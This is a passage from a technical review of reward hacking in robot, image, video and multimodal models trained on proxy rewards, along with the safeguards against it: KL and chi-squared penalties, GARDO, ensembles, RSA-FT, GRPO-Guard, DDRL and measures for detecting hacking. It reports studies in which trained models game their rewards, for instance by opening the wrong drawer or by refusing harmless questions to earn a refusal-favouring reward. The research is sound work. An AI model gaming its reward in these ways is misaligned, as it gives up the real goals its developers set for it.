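Developers can apply the rule before any training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score it with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with, developers should expect training to make them more common. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for this check, while a single training run used 5,040. If no simulator is available, people can label the outcomes by watching the videos.

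The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It would also have given a warning on the physical arm, where Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. In the drawer runs that could only choose starting noise, the difference between the wrong-object mean and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the change in wrong-object failures. The initial AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures correlated with that change at only 0.10.

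The rule predicts the size of a change less reliably. Luo and colleagues tilted the initial policy's attempts until the mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. For the first drawer policy, this predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, but the measured rise over all eight runs was 10.2 points. When they trained the second policy on a classifier that detects success, tilting predicted a 33-point rise in the success rate, but the measured rise was 16 points. Tilting can only reweight what the initial policy already does, while training can also create new behaviour. The check therefore can't predict an exploit that first appears during training. It also can't predict one that nobody thought to label.

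### Putting the other objects back

If the check predicts a problem, weaker optimisation won't solve it. With the second drawer policy, 10 rounds of Robometer training raised success by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. After 40 rounds, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8, so stopping after 10 rounds would have lost most of the improvement in success.

Luo and colleagues tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but this didn't help either. Since Robometer doesn't distinguish the drawers properly, the difference averaged −0.07 for successes and +0.02 for wrong-object failures.

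Their repair changes the video instead. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight moments the reward model uses. It moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders a new picture for Robometer to score. If the robot has pulled out the upper drawer, the new pictures show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed.

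On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and training broadly confirmed this. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as when true completion was the reward. In the stacking placement where Robometer had produced 69% wrong stacks, there were now none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training. Success rates were about equal.

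Re-rendering the images without resetting the objects did not help. In one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. This rule failed because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with it reduced successes to 25.

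The repair requires a simulator that can reset objects, so developers can't use it directly when training on a physical robot. It also removes evidence of accidental damage, so a robot that knocks over an unnamed glass would get the same score as one that leaves it standing. A task that requires moving an unnamed obstacle would need a different rule. Visual reward models already tend to overlook careless behaviour. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of them on a video in which a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three gave high rewards.

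### How far the results apply

The main findings come from only two tasks, both of which included a plausible wrong object close to the target. They therefore show that the failure can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Across the wider set of runs in which only the starting noise could be chosen, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. Those 11 covered both tasks and included rewards from LIV, a model that compares images with text.

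The evidence from the physical arm is weaker than that from simulation. It covers only the drawer task, with three trained policies per reward and 40 trials per policy. The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 points higher after training on Robometer than after training on true completion, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points. The interval for the benefit of the repair is almost as wide, from about 3 to 23 points.

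Other reward models also have trouble with wrong objects and places. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot moved an egg there instead. The paper reports that existing reward models often relied on rough cues about the object or action. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. General-purpose AI models recognised a dropped object as a setback much more reliably than an object put in the wrong place. The specialised reward models did better on wrong placements but detected at most half of them. Robometer's final scores were more reliable, and few failed attempts scored as highly as a typical success, so its mistake with the drawers doesn't extend to every scene.

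Each policy in *CriticHack* was trained for a single task. Larger policies that follow many instructions also act on the wrong object, though they might identify objects better. *InstructMove* (2026) examined 18 failures of one such policy, π0.5, and in 15 of them the robot lifted an object that resembled the target in colour, shape or another obvious feature. Training with a reward model that gives these attempts high scores could make them more common, but *CriticHack* didn't train a policy of this kind.

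## General safeguards and how far they work

Many of the repairs in earlier sections, such as artefact rewards for pictures, motion-aware rewards for video and applicability domains for molecules, correct only one kind of score. Developers can apply other safeguards to almost any score. They limit how far the model drifts, compare several scores, or change how training follows the score. Most of them also slow optimisation, which reduces the damage over a fixed number of training steps even if the safeguard does nothing else. A fair test therefore compares models at the same proxy score, which many published comparisons don't do.

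### The KL penalty and early stopping

The most common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to b times the KL divergence. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators with and without this penalty. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, images from both kinds of run showed similar hacking. This comparison was only qualitative.

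The tilted distribution may explain this. If training passes through tilted distributions with smaller and smaller b, a penalised run settles at one that an unpenalised run also passes through, so stopping the unpenalised run there would produce the same model. Gao and colleagues found something similar with language models, where a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

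Other results look more favourable. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which checks for the requested objects, colours and positions. Without a penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, while HPSv3, a preference score used as a held-out measure, fell from 9.70 to 6.91. With a penalty of b = 0.01, GenEval reached only 0.81, but HPSv3 rose to 10.17. The penalty therefore prevented damage over the 2,000 steps. However, these are final scores, and the unpenalised model may have been just as good when it passed 0.81 on GenEval, so the results are compatible with what Liang and colleagues saw.

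A strong penalty also limits useful learning. When He and colleagues trained the same generator to draw between one and nine objects, its accuracy rose from 28% to 77% without a penalty, but only to 56% at b = 0.01 and 41% at b = 0.04. The penalty adds computation too, because the reference model has to process every training sample.

Early stopping avoids that computation but needs a held-out measure that falls when quality does. It can also end training before the model has learned much, as it would have with the robot and the drawers. Developers have used KL penalties with text, images, video, speech and molecules, with varying results. A penalty kept a Japanese speech model from stretching its sentences. In one set of image experiments, scaling back the changes made by training worked better than either a penalty or early stopping.

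### What a KL limit can guarantee

Write the proxy score as the true value plus an error X, and suppose that steering may add at most K nats of KL divergence. The inequality behind the KL budgets for chatbots also limits the error. For any positive t,

average of X after steering ≤ [ K + log( average of exp(tX) before steering ) ] / t.

If X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2K). With σ = 1 and K = 0.5, errors can add at most 1 to the average score. If the proxy score has risen by 1.4, the true value must have risen by at least 0.4.

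This guarantee no longer holds if the average of exp(tX) is infinite for every positive t. That happens when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence without any gain in true value.

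For example, suppose that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. A steered model raises the probability of errors above some threshold t from 1/t³ to 1/t^0.8 and otherwise changes nothing. If true value is unrelated to the error, its average stays the same. The last column gives the largest rise possible if the error followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation:

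| Threshold t | Outputs above t after steering | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average proxy score | Largest rise with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8% | 0.66 | 2.1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.23 | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.40% | 0.057 | 6.0 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 0.012 | 9.5 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the model behaves normally more than 99.9% of the time and its KL divergence is tiny, yet its average proxy score has risen most. The KL divergence increases only with the logarithm of how much more common an output becomes, and when the scores have a heavy tail, they grow faster than that logarithm.

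The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for cases where the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. In these cases, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

The assumption that a proxy's errors are independent of the true values is a strong one. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for values above 1 or below −1, but its errors for the mediocre outputs in between have a standard deviation of 2. An output in the exact range must be 6 standard deviations above average to score 6, whereas a mediocre one needs an error of only about 3 standard deviations. Almost everything with a very high score is therefore mediocre, even though the errors average zero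 and have light tails.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for text. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search found no sign of a dangerous tail, though it covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

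Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain most over-optimisation of learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a reward model's errors depend on true value, as when it gives high scores to features that people dislike. Heavy tails are a more plausible danger with hand-written rewards that have no upper limit, like the energy reward that led a crystal generator to produce single elements. Capping the reward removes the tail but also any real differences beyond the cap. A trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

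### Limiting the chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence responds much more strongly when rare outputs become common. It is

χ² = average over p_ref of ( p(x)/p_ref(x) − 1 )².

In the heavy-tailed example, the χ² divergence rises from about 25 in the first row to about 400,000 in the last, while the KL divergence falls. For any error with a finite standard deviation σ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also guarantees that the average error can't rise by more than σ√χ².

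Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their safeguard on this idea. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over what the reference model does. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. Steering can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so

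rise in true reward ≥ [ rise in proxy − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ] / r.

Suppose that χ² = 1 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation, the most this limit allows. The true reward must then have risen by at least 0.63 standard deviations if r = 0.9, but by at least only 0.27 if r = 0.5. A weaker correlation therefore requires a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). To estimate r, developers need true ratings for some of the reference model's outputs.

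Laidlaw and colleagues also change which distribution the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the actions that two models choose in the same situation. Theirs compares how often the models end up in each situation and take each action there, because small changes in action can lead to very different situations. They tested it on simulated traffic, pandemic control, blood glucose control and chatbot training. Their penalty gave better true reward than the usual one in every setting, and its chi-squared version often did better than its KL version and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength. The method needs an additional network to estimate the divergence.

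*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for training directly on preferences. In its analysis, the error in the learned reward grows with the square root of 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty can cancel this growth, but a KL penalty can be too weak to do so because the KL divergence is never larger than χ² and can be far smaller. These results cover text and control problems, so they don't show how well a chi-squared penalty would work for images or video.

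### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Developers might look for a proxy that they can safely maximise instead of limiting the optimiser. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. They proved that, over all possible policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two average rewards is the same for every policy.

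Even if a proxy ranks every output correctly, raising its average score can lower the average true value. Suppose three outputs have true values of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy scores of 0, 1.5 and 2. A model that produces the best output 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 1.1 on both. Switching to a model that always produces the middle output raises the average proxy score to 1.5 but lowers the average true value to 1.

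The result is less bleak if developers choose from a finite list of policies, such as a few saved versions of a model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Under a mild condition, every finite list has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy without knowing the true reward. Under the strict definition, a proxy also counts as hackable even if training might never reach the hack, so a hackable proxy can still be useful.

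### GARDO's selective penalty

He and colleagues designed GARDO to keep the protection of a KL penalty without slowing all learning. They train on one proxy score but use two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, to find suspicious pictures. Each training round works as follows:

- For each picture, the program calculates what share of the other pictures in the batch it beats on each score. It subtracts the average of the two shares for the other reward models from the share for the proxy. If a picture beats 90% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 20% on the others, the difference is 0.65.
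- It applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the largest differences, about 10% of the batch.
- When the KL divergence passes a set limit, or after a set number of steps, the current model becomes the new reference model.
- The program measures how much each picture differs from the most similar one for the same prompt, using features from the image network DINOv3. It multiplies positive advantages by this distance, so a good picture earns more if it is unusual. It leaves negative advantages alone, so a bad picture gains nothing by being strange.

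They also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table compares GARDO with other training runs that do the same. Training lasted 600 steps on a text-reading reward and 2,000 on GenEval:

| Training | Text-reading score | HPSv3 | Variety | GenEval score | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
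| Penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without variety weighting | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reaches the same text-reading score as training without a penalty (0.92) but a much higher HPSv3 score, so it does more than slow optimisation. After training on one to nine objects, models drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time with GARDO and 28% with ordinary GRPO without a penalty.

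Its protection is incomplete. On GenEval, the HPSv3 score still ended below the original model's 9.70. When text-reading training continued from 600 to 1,400 steps, the reward rose to 0.96 while the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51. Replacing the reference model also lets the generator drift again from each new starting point, so its total distance from the original model has no fixed limit.

The variety measure uses the same kind of feature distance that GARDO rewards, so it is a weak held-out measure. He et al. tested GARDO on two image generators and with two training algorithms. GARDO must score every picture with additional reward models, and they leave open whether the extra computation would be practical for video.

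### Ensembles and combined rewards

Developers can train an ensemble of several reward models for the same goal and use a pessimistic score, such as the lowest of their scores, so that disagreement lowers the reward. An answer then can't earn a high reward by exploiting a mistake in only one model. If three models give one answer 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 and another 0.65, 0.65 and 0.60, the first has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum and so gets the higher reward.

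In 2023 tests on language models, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. If every model in an ensemble has learned that longer answers are better, the minimum of their scores still favours longer answers. The control-model test for molecules can also miss errors that the models share. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for scoring, and pessimistic scoring can reject a good answer merely because it is unfamiliar.

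Combining rewards for different goals makes it less likely that they all miss the same flaw. When Liang and colleagues trained with GenEval as the only reward, the requested objects appeared but backgrounds became simple or disappeared. Adding the preference score HPS produced richer scenes and delayed reward hacking. Reward hacking still came to dominate with long enough training, so they also recommend early stopping.

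Combining rewards reduces progress on each one. With their method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on GenEval alone, but 0.924 when trained equally on GenEval, HPS and CLIP. Its HPS score was 0.364 when trained on HPS alone and 0.313 with the mixture. He and colleagues also found that a mixture with 80% of the weight on text reading raised the text-reading score much more slowly than GARDO did.

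Liang and colleagues tested combined rewards only on images, but developers have also used them for video, speech and molecules. Developers have to choose the weights each time, and the method works only if every fault that matters lowers at least one score. Combining HPS with an object detector still didn't prevent distorted bodies.

### Smoothing the reward's gradient

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim compare the exploits found by DRaFT and similar gradient methods to adversarial examples. Their method, RSA-FT, favours images whose scores stay high after a small unfavourable change.

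At each training step, the program moves the picture slightly in the direction that lowers its reward fastest. It makes a similar small change to the generator's parameters, then updates the original parameters using the gradient computed after these changes. The changes lower the score much more for a picture on a narrow peak of the reward than for one on a broad plateau. The reward model needs no retraining.

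In one DRaFT run on HPS, Kim and Sim measured how far the reward fell after such a change. This sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which was used in training. Sharpness and picture quality may both simply have changed during training, so the correlations don't show that one caused the other.

The training results are stronger evidence. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a gradient method called AlignProp, the proxy score, HPS, rose from 23.6 to 24.9 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With RSA-FT added, HPS reached 32.0 and PickScore 21.53. Weaker optimisation can't explain the higher PickScore, because HPS rose further too.

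RSA-FT's gains were smaller on larger generators. For Stable Diffusion 3 with the ReFL training method, PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.37 after ordinary training and 22.41 with RSA-FT. Seventeen people preferred the look of RSA-FT's pictures in 57% to 65% of comparisons, although Kim and Sim consider this group too small for firm conclusions.

RSA-FT needs extra gradient calculations at each step and has been tested only on image generators trained with reward gradients. It also does little against broad biases. If a reward model scores saturated colours higher across a wide range of pictures, that bias is already smooth, so smoothing the reward does little to remove it.

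### Repairing GRPO's clipping rule

GRPO has a built-in safeguard, called clipping, that can fail in image generators. After each update, GRPO divides the probability of a denoising step under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated the picture. If the picture has a positive advantage, clipping stops rewarding further increases in this ratio once it exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small number.

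Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that flow models almost never reach this upper limit. Each denoising step draws from a bell curve, and an update moves the centre of that curve. The average logarithm of the ratio is then

−(distance moved)² / (2 × variance of the step's noise).

This is always negative, so the ratios tend to fall below 1. In Flow-GRPO, none of the measured ratios crossed the upper limit, so the limit did not restrain the updates that favour high-scoring pictures. The spread of the ratios also differed between steps, so a single limit couldn't suit every step.

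The repair adds the missing term back to the logarithm and rescales it so that the spread is similar at every step. It also evens out the influence of different steps on training, which had varied about twentyfold. The table compares models after equal numbers of training steps. Quality is the average of HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the original model scores 1:

| Generator and reward | Proxy, ordinary | Proxy, repaired | Quality, ordinary | Quality, repaired |
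|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text reading | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, text reading | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The proxy scores are nearly equal, so the repair did more than delay the damage. But the repaired runs also used lower learning rates, which may account for part of the difference. In the PickScore row, ordinary training raised measured quality while producing nearly identical faces and distorted bodies, which shows the limits of automatic measures.

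The repair needs no extra reward model and can be combined with a KL penalty. In a text-reading test in the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, the combination did better than the penalty alone. Wang and colleagues tested only images, and they acknowledge that even when the limits on each update work, they can't correct a reward that gives the wrong pictures higher scores.

### Real data and whole batches

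A KL penalty depends on the reference model being reliable for whatever the steered model generates. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (NVIDIA, 2025) argues that diffusion models violate this assumption. During reward training, the steered model can reach noisy images or videos unlike any the reference model learned from, and the reference model's predictions for them are unreliable. In the paper's video experiments, unrealistic noise textures appeared even when the KL penalty was much stronger and the divergence remained stable.

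Its method, DDRL, uses examples as the anchor instead of a reference model. The generator trains on the reward while continuing its ordinary denoising training on real data, or on synthetic data made in advance. This corresponds to limiting the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions and averages over the data rather than over the generator's own outputs. Developers need a supply of good examples but no longer have to keep a copy of the reference model.

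A forward KL penalty mainly prevents the generator from losing coverage of the data. Suppose the generator keeps 95% of its probability distributed like the data and puts 5% on a new exploit. The forward KL divergence is −log 0.95, or 0.05 nats, however strange the exploit is. The ordinary KL divergence would be 0.84 nats if the reference model produced the exploit once in a billion outputs, and more if the exploit were rarer. The forward KL penalty should therefore help preserve variety, but a large enough reward for an exploit could still outweigh it.

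NVIDIA tested DDRL on video generators with 2 and 14 billion parameters and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using more than a million GPU hours. In thousands of blind comparisons covering both video and images, people preferred DDRL's results to those of the other training methods, which is unusually broad human evidence.

Rewards that score outputs one at a time miss mode collapse. A reward for a whole batch can detect it, for example by comparing the batch's statistics with those of real pictures. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses an approach based on whole distributions and includes GenEval among its tests. However, each batch score requires many outputs, and a small batch gives only a rough estimate of the generator's variety.

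### Detecting reward hacking during training

Stopping or correcting a run requires noticing the problem, and a rising reward gives no warning. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured hacking in models that answer questions about images. A much larger model judged the answers. In the main experiments it took no part in training, so it served as a held-out measure. They compared each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning, using three main measures:

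- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's answers that the judge classifies as hacking.
- The reward–oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score, from 0 to 10. If it is negative while the reward rises, the proxy and the goal have come apart.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the share of hacking among only those answers whose proxy score rose.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers are hacks, and that the proxy score rose on 400 answers, 180 of them hacks. The hacking rate is 30%, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 45%, so reward rose disproportionately on bad answers. The measure doesn't check whether the original answer to the same question was also bad, so such a difference doesn't prove that training created new failures, although Yao and colleagues interpret it that way.

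In the study's main task, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the outcome and strongly favoured refusals. After training on it, a model with 2 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 42.6% and a reward–oracle gap of −0.98. At 32 billion parameters, the hacking rate was 18.3%, but 54.9% of answers were worse than before training. A reward that also checked for keywords from reference answers made the average change positive at every size, but 26.4% of the largest model's answers got worse.

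Adding more information to the reward didn't always help. When Yao and colleagues added keyword checks for visual evidence, the 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear questions and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. The model could mention the expected objects without using the image properly. On chart questions, a judge that assessed the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking.

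They also compared three training algorithms on an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal and −1 for anything else. Across three model sizes, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% for GRPO and 67% to 68% for RLOO, a related algorithm. But RLOO also raised the reward fastest in the 2-billion-parameter model, so its higher hacking rate there may partly reflect stronger optimisation rather than a weakness of the algorithm.

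These measures require answers from both the original and the trained model, and a judge that is more reliable than the reward. Yao and colleagues tested them only on written answers about images. For video or speech, the judge would need to detect missing movement or a flat voice, which several automatic measures in those fields fail to do. For molecules, the judge would have to be a laboratory test, which is too slow to run throughout training. For robots, the check on labelled outcomes can give a warning before training starts.
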